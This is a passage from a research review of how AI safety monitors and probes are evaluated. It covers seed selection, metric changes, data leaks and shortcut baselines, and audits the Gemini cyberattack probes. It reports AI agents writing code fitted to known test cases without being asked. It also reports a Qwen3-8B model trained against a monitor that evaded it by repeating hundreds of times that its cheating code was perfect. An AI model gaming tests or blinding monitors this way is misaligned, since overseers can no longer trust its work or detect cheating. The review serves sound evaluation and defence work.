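Gençay ran 53 searches, each with a budget of about 100 strategies, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 37 of them, a strategy had to clear a bar to be certified, and 36 of those ended with no certified strategy. The other 16 had no bar, and all of them produced a strategy. Gençay then tested every selected strategy on later market data. The 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio included zero in every case, including that of the one certified strategy, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 (interval −0.29 to 1.54).

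The bar therefore didn't help the searches find better strategies, but it stopped nearly all of them from reporting weak ones as discoveries. The results give much less evidence about how often the bar would reject a strategy that works, because no search produced one that the later data could confirm. This missing evidence matters more for monitors, because deflation can reject good designs when the designs vary in real quality.

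The most useful result for a team paying for computation may be about when to stop a search. Gençay stopped three searches once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after eight or nine trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, and also certified nothing.

### Programs that fit the test configurations

A search can exploit recognisable features of the test cases as well as luck, because an AI agent can write a program that treats those cases differently. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found this in searches for faster programs for graphics chips. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each rewrote programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. After every round, the search kept the new version if it ran faster on a few known configurations, such as particular problem sizes. Gallego then measured the final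 version on a configuration the search had never run.

No prompt asked the models to game the test. Even so, of 53 winners that were at least 5% faster on the known configurations, 16 (30%) failed to carry the gain over to the held-out one. Gallego examined all 16:

- Nine were tuned to the known configurations. On one task, every known case had a parameter equal to 2, so Claude wrote a fast path for that value. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the known cases and 0.90 times as fast on the held-out case, where the parameter was 3.
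- Two gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration, in parts of the program that the search had never run.
- Three used a general method that suited the known data, such as evenly spread numbers, and lost their advantage when the data changed.
- Two were harmless, because the original program was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration.

The 30% leaves out some programs that passed the final check for the wrong reason. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and in four searches the winning program contained code written specially for it. When Gallego removed the information and reran those tasks, the special code disappeared in all four. On the held-out case, one model's program fell from 2.31 times the original's speed to 0.68 times. Removing the information did not change the overall share of programs that passed, so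 the leak mattered only for certain tasks.

Gallego ran each combination of model and task once, for 10 to 15 rounds on one type of computer, so the 30% is a rough figure. The experiment is good evidence that the behaviour occurs without any instruction to cheat, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour would be in a search for monitors. A monitor could fail in a similar way if an agent wrote a rule or prompt around phrases that happened to appear in the validation attacks. The table adapts Gallego's six rules to that case.

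| Rule from the program searches | Application to a monitor search |
|---|---|
| Check whether the task description reveals the held-out cases | Remove the names and examples of sealed attack families from everything the agent can read |
| Don't trust held-out cases that come from a short, guessable list | Include new kinds of attack, not only well-known jailbreaks |
| Don't rely on instructions that forbid gaming | Keep the sealed labels where the agent has no access |
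| Inspect the code, but also run it on unexpected cases | Look for phrases copied from templates, then test reworded attacks |
| Measure performance on held-out cases, not just validity | Compare detection and false-alarm rates with the baseline's |
| Report why each failure happened | Separate copied phrases, narrow strategies and attacks that no design catches |

The second rule limits what secrecy can achieve. Some held-out configurations came from public standards, and a model wrote special code for one of them without any hint. A model could guess a famous jailbreak just as easily. Gallego's most informative checks changed something the models couldn't look up, such as the distribution of the data.

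Gallego also proves that a search can inflate a score even if it learns only whether each new version beat the old one. The possible inflation grows with the number of bits of information the search receives (one bit is a yes-or-no answer). The models' searches used about three independent configurations. Guaranteeing that a score is accurate to within a tenth of the scoring range, even in the worst case, would require about 530 for ten rounds with one bit each, and about 67,000 with the detailed speed measurements that the models actually received.

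For a monitor scored on 400 attacks, the same formula gives a worst-case error of about 12 points after ten yes-or-no answers. If the agent instead learns which of the 400 attacks each design missed, it receives up to 400 bits per round, and after ten rounds the formula gives no guarantee. Agents need to study failures to improve a design, so the team can give them missed attacks from the training set or a separate pool, as the study of self-improvement loops did. For the attacks it uses for selection, the team can return only a single pass or fail for the whole set.

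## A worked audit: the search behind Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues describe the search behind the Gemini probes in unusual detail. They report discarded random seeds, a metric they abandoned and prompts that didn't help, so an outsider can reconstruct most of a trial ledger and check how each choice could have affected the results. An auditor would find most of the problems through details they volunteered.

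### The task and the error measure

The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on a user's prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble questions from defenders and ordinary programmers. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a harmful request in a long one. Training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers trained nearly all their designs on 3,175 examples without long prompts and looked for designs that would still work on long ones.

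The test set has nine kinds of prompt, four benign and five harmful. The validation data, which the researchers used to choose seeds and thresholds, covers only two of them: ordinary short benign prompts and short attacks. Even these differ from their test versions. For example, the benign test prompts are all about coding, and none of the benign validation prompts are. The researchers did this deliberately to avoid tuning the thresholds on the same kind of data they tested on. They also excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request matched one in the training data.

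To rank monitors on one scale, they combine the nine error rates into a weighted error:

error = (50A + 2B + 5C) / 57.

A is the average false-alarm rate on the two sets of ordinary benign prompts, B is the average false-alarm rate on the two sets of hard negatives (harmless questions about security), and C is the average share of attacks missed across the five harmful sets. The paper's printed formula gives each data set its own weight, which would put Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted monitor, at about 3.1%. The reported 2.04% and every other result in the main table match the version with averages.

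The ordinary long benign set has only 812 test prompts but carries 44% of the total weight, so a single false alarm on it raises the weighted error by 0.05 percentage points, as much as missing another 3% of the attacks in one harmful set. The harmful sets also contain less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts would. The researchers list 17,108 jailbreak prompts, but made them by applying known jailbreaks to the short attacks, of which they list 918.

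### Reconstructing the ledger

The strongest earlier design was the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. In a very long prompt, one harmful sentence may barely change that average. The researchers' MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token instead, and their rolling attention probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. They selected the rolling attention probe for their later experiments.

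| Part of the search | Trials disclosed | Data used to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| Probe designs and seeds | 13 designs with 100 seeds each | Validation data |
| Programs written by AlphaEvolve | About 2,500 | Validation data and some long prompts |
| Prompts for language-model monitors | 9 | Test or training data (the paper gives both) |
| Error measures | 3, plus a separate one for AlphaEvolve | Earlier results |
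| Cascade thresholds | All possible pairs | Test data |

The first two rows total about 3,800 trials. Most of those trials didn't use the test data, so it would make no sense to deflate the final test scores for all of them. Making three or four decisions after seeing test results could inflate those scores more than comparing a thousand seeds on validation data.

This record of the search is incomplete. The 2,500 programs come from one large run, but the researchers typically did smaller runs first, studied why the results fell short on other measures, and then ran the search again. They also tuned the learning rate, batch size and regularisation for attention-based probes. On a separate collection of public data sets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression, another linear method, in earlier work. They attribute the gap to settings tuned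 for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters, and used the earlier results as the linear baseline for those data sets. They made no such substitution in the cyberattack comparison, so the linear probes there may be weaker than they should be.

The researchers also compared nine prompts for the language models. Colleagues supplied the first, and the researchers wrote eight more, some in response to mistakes that the classifiers had made. They kept the original because none of the others beat it on both false alarms and missed attacks. Since the comparison didn't change the prompt, it can't have inflated the language models' scores, but it may have left them too low. The researchers could set each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error, but a prompted model only answers yes or no, so the wording of its prompt is the main way to trade false alarms against misses. A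 prompt that raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks could have had a lower weighted error, and the researchers would still have rejected it because it wasn't better on both counts.

### A hundred seeds for each design

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points (seeds), chose the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. Test loss is the weighted error written as a fraction, so 0.025 means 2.5%. The table gives their results for ten designs. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is how much lower the reported loss would have been if they had chosen the seed with the lowest test loss.

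| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, MultiMax scoring | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| AlphaEvolve, early program | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
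| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads, MultiMax scoring | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Linear, moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| Average | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

(A head is one of several scorers that work in parallel within a probe. The standard number here is ten.)

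Choosing seeds on validation data lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. The median reduction was only 0.003; the average is higher because two unstable designs with MultiMax scoring account for about 70% of the total reduction. The test data played no part in choosing the seeds, so selection luck did not inflate these reductions.

Choosing on the test data would have lowered the reported loss by a further 0.014 on average. That figure is an upper bound on the luck such a choice would have added, because the best seed on the test data can also be better in reality. The validation data contains no long prompts, so it can't identify seeds that handle them well, whereas the test data can. The 0.014 includes both this real advantage and luck, and only the luck would vanish on new prompts. (The bound holds on average, provided that seeds chosen on the test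 data are really at least as good there as those chosen on validation data.)

How much of the improvement from choosing the best seed is luck depends on the probe design. For the selected probe, the standard error of the test loss is about 0.002, so the best of 100 equally good seeds with independent errors would look about 0.005 better than it is. Choosing the best seed reduced the loss by 0.004, which could be entirely luck. For the linear probe with a moving average, the same calculation gives about 0.014, but the loss fell by 0.039, so most of that reduction must reflect real differences between seeds.

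Choosing seeds on the test data could also have reversed the paper's main comparison. The old attention probe's best seed on the test data has a loss of 0.018, lower than the loss of any new design whose seed was chosen on validation data. A less careful team could have made almost any design look best by choosing its seed on the test data and the other designs' seeds on validation data.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into architecture than into seeds. They compare a test loss of 0.025 for the best architecture with 0.064 for a linear probe, a difference 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. They describe both figures as results for median seeds, but the lowest median in their table is 0.027, and the 0.025 comes from seeds chosen on validation data. Using medians for both reduces the difference slightly, from 0.039 to 0.037.

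The advice is sound for a team that still uses a linear probe, even if better tuning would have narrowed the gap. It doesn't help a team choose among the new designs, because the median losses in the first four rows differ by at most 0.004, less than the average gain from choosing a seed.

### AlphaEvolve and "climbing randomness"

AlphaEvolve wrote about 2,500 variations on a simple attention probe, using the highest-scoring programs so far as examples. The researchers report that the search roughly halved the attention probe's test error. They later retrained the winning design on more varied data and scored it with their final error measure. Its error was 2.53%, which is 28% lower than the attention probe's 3.53%.

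The Google DeepMind team believes that a large drop in error early in the search came partly from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happen to do better on the chosen measure. The search then used programs that had scored well thanks to a lucky seed as examples for later programs. The team also says that test results improved less than the validation curve would suggest. Selection luck produces this pattern, although the change in the kind of data between validation and test probably contributed.

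To reduce the noise, the Google DeepMind team scored each program with several seeds. They also tried simulating the search before using more computation. In the simulation, each program had a random true improvement over the starting program and a random measurement error. A monitor team could run the same kind of simulation with its own numbers to see how much progress a search would appear to make if most of its programs were no better than the starting program.

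The later part of the search did lower the test loss, from 0.029 for the early program to 0.025 for the final one. The early program is a MultiMax probe that also learns how much weight to give each head. But neither program showed an advantage over the attention probe on nine public data sets used as a further check. The median AUROC was 0.9834 for the attention probe, 0.9833 for the final program and 0.9830 for the early program.

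The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for an attacking model, which wrote one of the five harmful test sets. The scoring program counted a missing reply as a successful attack, so early runs found prompts long enough to crash the server. The researchers changed the scoring rule, since more seeds would not have fixed this. The improved instructions raised the attack success rate from 20% to 26%. Without knowing how many instructions were tried, a reader can't tell how much of that gain was luck.

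### The metric changed once

The first version of the error measure gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The researchers raised it to 5 after finding that the lower weight led to few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. They say they changed the weight once, and publish the results under both weights. They also sometimes used a third measure with hard limits on false alarms, but dropped it because small changes in a probe could make its score jump.

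The table compares seven of the 15 monitors that have results under both weights. The error rates in the two columns are on different scales, so only the ranks are comparable.

| Monitor | Error with final weight of 5 | Rank | Error with earlier weight of 1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1 | 1.32% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 2 | 0.94% | 3 (tied) |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax scoring | 2.50% | 3 | 0.95% | 5 |
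| AlphaEvolve, final program | 2.53% | 4 | 0.96% | 6 (tied) |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 2.64% | 5 | 0.88% | 2 |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 2.74% | 6 | 0.87% | 1 |
| Attention | 3.53% | 8 | 0.94% | 3 (tied) |

The change made the new probes look better compared with the old attention probe. Under the earlier weight, the attention probe missed 92% of long attacks and still tied for third place, because those misses added only about 0.35 points to its error. A measure that is barely affected by such a failure is a poor guide for choosing a monitor, so the researchers had a good reason to replace it.

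The same change made the probes look worse against language models. The selected probe beat all three Gemini models under the earlier weight but lost to two of them under the final one. Deliberate p-hacking is therefore an unlikely explanation, since a team looking for the most flattering measure would have had reason to keep the earlier weight. Some of the paper's claims still fit the old ranking better. For example, one figure caption says the probes perform better than language models, but in the main results both Flash and Pro have lower errors than every probe.

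The right weight depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, which a company can decide before it has any results. The audit doesn't show that either weight is correct. When a ranking depends this much on the weight, the separate error rates, which the researchers publish, are more useful than the total.

### Long prompts in both the search and the evaluation

AlphaEvolve received feedback on some long prompts, a type of prompt that the main comparison reserves for testing. The paper is inconsistent about which ones. The main text says that the search objective excluded false alarms on long benign prompts, but an appendix lists them in the objective with a weight of 40. The appendices also list separate validation and test portions for the long prompts but don't make clear which one AlphaEvolve used. If it used only the validation portion, the search could adapt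 to long prompts in general but not to the specific test cases.

Kramár and colleagues offer two reasons to think that this did not significantly contaminate the results, but neither settles the matter. First, they retrained AlphaEvolve's designs on the final training data. Retraining replaces a probe's weights but keeps the architecture the search had selected. Second, the designs also did well with a different language model on public data sets. Those data sets cover subjects such as ethics and news topics, so they don't test whether a probe can find an attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

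The size of the improvement is more convincing. The reported miss rates on long attacks match a test set of 231 prompts, although an appendix lists 1,718. On that basis, the attention probe missed 203 attacks and AlphaEvolve's final program missed 11, an improvement of 83 percentage points. If AlphaEvolve had scored 2,500 equally good, independent designs on those 231 attacks, the best would have gained at most about 12 points by luck. Feedback between rounds could raise that figure, but the hand-designed rolling attention probe missed only seven attacks. The improvement also has a clear explanation, since both designs avoid averaging a short attack with a large amount of harmless text.

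The long test sets also helped to shape the hand-made designs. The researchers say they developed MultiMax after finding that attention probes did badly on long prompts. Small differences between the new designs on those same test sets are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. The main table's miss rate for an attention probe trained on long prompts needs particular caution. It doesn't correspond to a whole number of attacks out of 231, so the researchers may have tested that probe on different examples from the others.

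### Cascade thresholds set on the test data

The researchers first say they used validation data to set the thresholds of their cascade, which combines a probe with a Gemini model. But in their results, they say they swept over thresholds and plotted the outcomes on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter.

A cascade has two thresholds, but the one-parameter defence is reasonable if the parameter is the share of prompts passed to the language model and the best pair of thresholds is computed for each share. Neighbouring settings make nearly identical decisions, so the effective number of trials is small. Some bias remains, because a sweep on the test data will find thresholds where a slight change removes a single false alarm on the long benign set, which lowers the error by 0.05 points.

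This matters most for the claim that a cascade has lower error than either of its parts, because the researchers take the lowest point on each curve as the best setting. They warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap. They could have removed the problem with almost no extra work by choosing the thresholds on validation data and plotting only that setting on the test data.

### What the best-of-100 bootstrap covers

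The researchers also wanted to know whether one design would still beat another if they trained both again. They estimated this with a bootstrap over seeds:

1. Draw 100 seeds at random from a design's 100 trained seeds, allowing repeats.
2. Choose the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss and note its test loss.
3. Do the same for the other design, and record which test loss is lower.
4. Repeat many times and report how often the first design wins.

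This rightly repeats the choice of seed in every draw. The selected probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of draws and both linear probes in all of them. It beat AlphaEvolve's final program in 51% of draws and the version of itself with MultiMax scoring in 48%. Those two results are close to chance, and the researchers rightly say they can't identify a single best design.

The researchers also say that all three of their top designs significantly outperform every baseline. The version with MultiMax scoring is listed as beating the attention probe in more than 91% of draws, which may fall short of the usual 95% standard. The selected probe meets that standard in all its comparisons. The researchers chose it after seeing the test results, which can favour a lucky score, but they rejected a version with a lower error because its results varied more between seeds.

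The bootstrap depends on very few seeds. The seed with the lowest validation loss appears in 63% of draws and is selected every time it appears, and the three seeds with the lowest losses together account for 95% of selections. The researchers noticed that the same seed kept being selected when they calculated error bars for their figures. For those error bars, they smoothed the distribution of validation and test losses and drew 20,000 sets of artificial seeds from it. The comparisons between designs appear to use the original seeds.

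The bootstrap also uses the same test prompts in every draw, so it leaves out the uncertainty from sampling those prompts. The researchers include this uncertainty for the language models but not for the probes, because they consider the choice of seed the larger source. For the selected probe, however, the two sources seem to be about the same size. The probe raised ten false alarms on the 812 long benign prompts, and the uncertainty in that count alone gives its 2.64% error a standard error of about 0.17 points. Its best seed on the test data was 0.5 points better than its median seed, which suggests that the losses of its 100 seeds have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

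This extra uncertainty is too small to account for the probe's 0.89-point lead over the attention probe, but it could account for the 0.14-point difference between the selected probe and the version with MultiMax scoring, because that difference is equivalent to fewer than three false alarms on the long benign set.

The bootstrap also treats the architectures as fixed, so it would produce the same result whether AlphaEvolve had tried two programs or 2,500. To account for the search, the researchers would have had to run AlphaEvolve several times from the start and compare the winning programs. Because they don't publish results for each prompt, outsiders can't calculate the correlation between designs or the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO).

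### Does a new kind of probe improve the final choice?

A developer who already has several kinds of probe may want to know whether adding a new kind to the candidates would improve the probe that gets chosen. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this for probes based on sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, which could make it easier to train a probe on little data.

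The researchers call their test the "quiver of arrows", with each kind of probe as an arrow:

1. Train five standard kinds of probe, choose the one with the highest validation AUROC, and record its test AUROC.
2. Add the new probes to the list and choose again in the same way.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second, and average the difference over many data sets.

The new probes can change the result only if one of them is selected for its validation score. If that score was high by luck, the test score falls. Luck in the search therefore makes the new method look worse, whereas it would make the method look better if the researchers reported its best test score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several new probes at once puts the new method at a disadvantage because it creates more chances to overfit. But a real developer who adds the probes to the list faces the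 same risk.

On 113 data sets with plenty of balanced training data, the procedure selected a sparse-autoencoder probe 14 times, and the average test score fell slightly. Sparse-autoencoder probes also did not meaningfully improve the average score when training examples were scarce or one class was rare.

The same study shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Most of the probes read only a prompt's last token. When the sparse-autoencoder probes did too, they beat the last-token baselines on 2.2% of 60 data sets. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the sparse-autoencoder probes information from every token, and the share rose to 19.6%. They would have reported that figure if they had improved only those probes, but they also let the baselines use every token by adding an attention probe, and the share fell to 8.7%.

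Kantamneni and colleagues admit one slight leak from the test data. They used test scores to choose which sparse autoencoders, and how many features, to use in the later experiments. They defend this by saying they relied on trends across many data sets, which are much like general advice to a future user. The leak is also less worrying than usual because it could only have helped the sparse autoencoders, which still lost the comparison.

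The Gemini bootstrap and the quiver test can give different results for the same design. A new probe might beat each older one in a direct comparison but not improve the final choice, because the validation data doesn't show when it is better. This could easily happen with the Gemini probes, whose main advantage is on long prompts, which the validation data lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues had this problem in their experiments with mislabelled training data or a change in the kind of prompt. Their validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared two fixed probes directly. To run the quiver test on the Gemini probes, a team would first have to add long prompts to its validation set.

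### Questions for any monitor paper

| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| How many designs, seeds, prompts and programs did the team try? | A count of each, including preliminary runs |
| Which data did the team use to judge each trial? | A list of every decision that used test results |
| When did the team fix the metric? | The date, and the results under any earlier metric |
| How much tuning did the baselines get? | The number of trials for each baseline and for the new design |
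| How many independent cases are behind each error rate? | The size of each test set and the number of original requests it came from |
| What do the error bars cover? | Separate figures for seeds, test cases and the search |
| Does the new design improve the final choice? | Test scores of the design chosen on validation data, with and without the new option |
| Can outsiders check the calculations? | Results for each transcript, or at least exact counts |

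## Errors that no correction for multiple testing removes

Deflation, shrinkage and the PBO all deal with luck, so they don't protect against a score that is wrong for another reason. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay demonstrated this by planting a trading strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the data for choosing strategies and 51.5 on later, held-out data. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum, and it passed the PBO test because a strategy with this information will rank first on whichever half of the data the analyst uses for testing. Holding data back doesn't expose the error either, because the held-out data contains the same leak.

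Gençay prevents leaks by leaving future prices out of the fixed set of building blocks the language model can use. The planted leak was deliberately extreme, and a smaller one would be harder to notice. Still, Gençay advises reviewers who see a Sharpe ratio above ten to suspect the data first. The same advice applies to a near-perfect AUROC on a hard monitoring task.

### Leaks and shortcuts in monitor data

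Grouped splitting stops a probe from scoring well by memorizing duplicated prompts or shared templates, but it doesn't help when all the attacks differ from all the benign prompts in some irrelevant way, such as length or writing style. That difference appears in every split, including the sealed test set.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, describe several such errors in their own work. A program for loading training examples once returned placeholder text, so a probe could get a perfect score by spotting the placeholders. They also used one classifier both to create the labels and as a monitor under test, which guaranteed it an AUROC of 1.00. Another mistake reversed a language model's scores, which lowered its AUROC from 0.938 to 0.150. This raised the probe's apparent lead over the model from 0.030 to 0.818, a far larger increase than selection luck usually produces.

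In one test scenario, the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. The researchers checked for shortcuts by replacing words with synonyms and measuring how far the AUROC fell. It fell by only 0.007, so the probe passed, but such a check covers only the features it changes, and this one left the item numbers in place.

A more direct test is a shortcut baseline, a simple classifier given only a feature that shouldn't be enough to determine the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained one using only which words and word pairs a text contained. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets. They had already excluded another dataset after finding 53.6% label leakage between its training and test sets.

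If a baseline that uses only word counts scores 0.95, a probe's 0.97 on the same data is weak evidence that the probe recognises anything beyond vocabulary. The probe may not rely on the same words as the baseline, however, and some words are legitimate evidence of harm. A team should therefore report both scores.

Wu and Wei also built datasets from minimal pairs, which are two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, one request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless counterpart asks the same about stage money. Claude wrote the pairs, and at first its word choice still leaked information about the label. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. The researchers had to track such words and edit pairs to reduce the imbalances, and they roughly halved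 the one for "never".

The length of a reply can predict its label as well as the wording does. Li and colleagues tested probes on conversations in which the model adopted different personas. On Llama 3.1 8B, reply length predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. Length was less predictive on the other three models, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.71, but it still beat the probe on two of them. Without the length baseline, the probes would have looked successful, because they beat the study's original comparison classifier in 11 of 12 runs.

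### Harmful requests and harmful replies

A monitor can also accurately detect something other than what its users need to know. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scores the case 0.998, while a probe trained to predict harmful replies scores it 0.069. Both scores are right, but only the second helps a company predict whether its model will reply harmfully.

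The researchers propose eleven checks for a probe, eight of which concern its predictions. They chose the thresholds themselves, and the last column gives the overall results for their own probes.

| Check | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples express the intended concept, with no placeholders | Partial |
| Layer | Chosen from the middle or later layers, with results for nearby layers | Pass |
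| Shortcuts | AUROC falls by less than 0.15 after rewording | Pass |
| New categories | AUROC of at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training | Pass |
| Length | AUROC changes by at most 0.05 when lengths match | Partial |
| Ordinary conversations | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real users' conversations | Partial |
| Input baseline | AUROC at least 0.10 above a classifier that sees only the model's input embeddings | Pass |
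| Shuffled labels | AUROC within 0.05 of chance after retraining on shuffled labels | Pass |

Two other checks test whether the probe's direction in the activations influences the model's behaviour, and the last check measures how well the probe withstands direct changes to the activations.

In the main comparison, the probes recognised harmful requests with an average AUROC of 0.98, against 0.90 for a pool of three guard models (language models trained to classify unsafe text). For predicting harmful replies, the probes scored 0.83 and the pool 0.84. The probes were 0.018 ahead of the best single guard model on requests and 0.010 behind the best one on replies. The researchers picked those guard models and the type of probe after seeing the results, so differences this small could be due to lucky selection. The prompts also contained the revealing item numbers.

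A later experiment fixed the numbering and kept repeated requests together. The researchers trained new probes directly on labels for the replies, using only activations from the prompt. The AUROC was 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for the other three models. Among harmful requests alone, the Llama probe still reached 0.973, so it did more than recognise harmful topics. Probes can therefore predict a model's behaviour, but a team has to train and test them on behaviour to find out whether they do.

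### Comparison at a matched false-alarm rate

The monitored model refuses many harmful requests on its own, so its refusals already act as a detector. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use these refusals as a baseline. They count how many benign prompts the model refuses, set the monitor's threshold so that it flags the same number of benign prompts, and compare how many harmful prompts the monitor and the refusals each catch.

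The study tested 15 open models on 2,248 prompts, mostly harmful requests disguised with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, along with harmless requests made to sound alarming or wrapped in similar jailbreaks. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts. The table gives median detection rates at each model's own false-alarm rate. The Latent Guard monitor compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples.

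| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 43.9% |

Latent Guard does much better just before the reply because the activations there reflect the model's decision about whether to refuse. In a test on prompts that one model refused and another answered, Latent Guard's score tended to follow each model's own decision, which a score that depended only on the prompt could not do. Latent Guard can therefore detect prompts that the model nearly refused, but it misses harmful prompts that the model also fails to recognize. For example, when a user asked about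 fabricating invoices and presented the request as fraud prevention, Gemma explained the techniques, and neither version of Latent Guard flagged the prompt.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases. When they audited replies to 135 harmful prompts that the search had counted as answered, only 13 gave harmful help. The models' true refusal rate was therefore higher than 32%, so the comparison overstates Latent Guard's lead. Second, a company would normally use a monitor in addition to refusals, so the share of answered harmful prompts that the monitor catches is a more useful measure. This was 18% for Latent Guard just before the reply and 19% for Llama Guard 3, so the two are about equally useful as a second defence.

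When monitors are compared at matched false-alarm rates, the choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the matching. With the threshold set using only alarming but harmless requests, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusals did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak-style text, compared with 4% for refusals. A team should match false-alarm rates on the mix of traffic it expects and report the rate for each kind of harmless prompt.

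### Prompts unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a team uses to develop a monitor and the data the monitor later runs on. Mishra and colleagues also tested the monitors on 600 held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 1.000 and every activation monitor scored at least 0.998, so these scores gave no basis for choosing among them. On the separate set of reworded prompts, Llama Guard 3 and the linear probe fell to about 0.81 and the original Latent Guard to 0.62.

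Scores can fall sharply even within one benchmark. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and held out a random fifth of the training data for validation. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best linear probe had an F1 score of 95.5 on the validation data and 84.6 on the benchmark's test set. Their more complex polynomial probe fell from 97.3 to 84.8, so its lead almost disappeared. With about 1,700 test prompts, sampling error is around one point, too small to explain either drop. The validation prompts probably resembled the training prompts too closely.

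The researchers also tested the probes on three other datasets, without retraining them or changing the threshold. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, the probes caught 79% to 83% of toxic prompts, but only 33% to 44% of their alarms were correct. The researchers attribute the false alarms mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that is labeled non-toxic in ToxicChat.

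The rarity of toxic prompts also explains much of the low precision. The linear probe flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts. If half of the prompts had been toxic, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of 86% instead of 33%. The results on OpenAI's moderation dataset are stronger evidence of a mismatch in definitions, because the probes flagged about a third of its harmless texts. On HarmBench, the probes caught at least 99% of prompts, but all 200 were harmful, so that test can't measure false alarms.

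Correcting for the number of designs wouldn't have predicted any of these drops. A team needs to test on data from sources it left out of training and report results for each source separately. The team can reduce false alarms by resetting the threshold on benign traffic from its own deployment, but this lowers the detection rate. Resetting the threshold won't fix a disagreement about what counts as harmful, so the team has to relabel some examples under its own policy.

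### Held-out monitors and a changing model

Developers may train a model to avoid one monitor's alarms and keep a second monitor out of training as an independent check. Even if the second monitor's labels and threshold stay secret, it may stop working because training changes the model's behaviour.

Researchers recently trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could cheat by writing code that passed only a visible test. They rewarded the model for passing the test and penalised it when a chosen monitor flagged its answer as suspicious. They then measured how six monitors performed, four based on language models and two on probes. The probes always processed the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so any decline in their performance came from changes in what the trained model wrote.

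In one run, a model was trained against a weak language-model monitor that read its reasoning and code. The model began to repeat, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. This stopped the weak monitor from detecting the cheating and made the probes useless. A stronger monitor that was not used in training still flagged the cheating as suspicious, but it now flagged honest answers too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

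The pattern varied across runs. Training against a probe tended to weaken the language-model monitors, while training against a strong language-model monitor seemed to improve most of the others. The researchers used one model and one task, often with few runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Still, the results show that keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee it stays accurate.

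If cheating now gets lower suspicion scores but still scores higher than honest work, the team can lower the threshold. If the scores overlap, the team needs a new monitor. It must label fresh transcripts from the updated model to find out which has happened. Checking several times during training can reveal a decline early, but if developers adjust the training after each check, the held-out monitor's results are guiding the training and no longer provide an independent test.

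### Labels for misalignment

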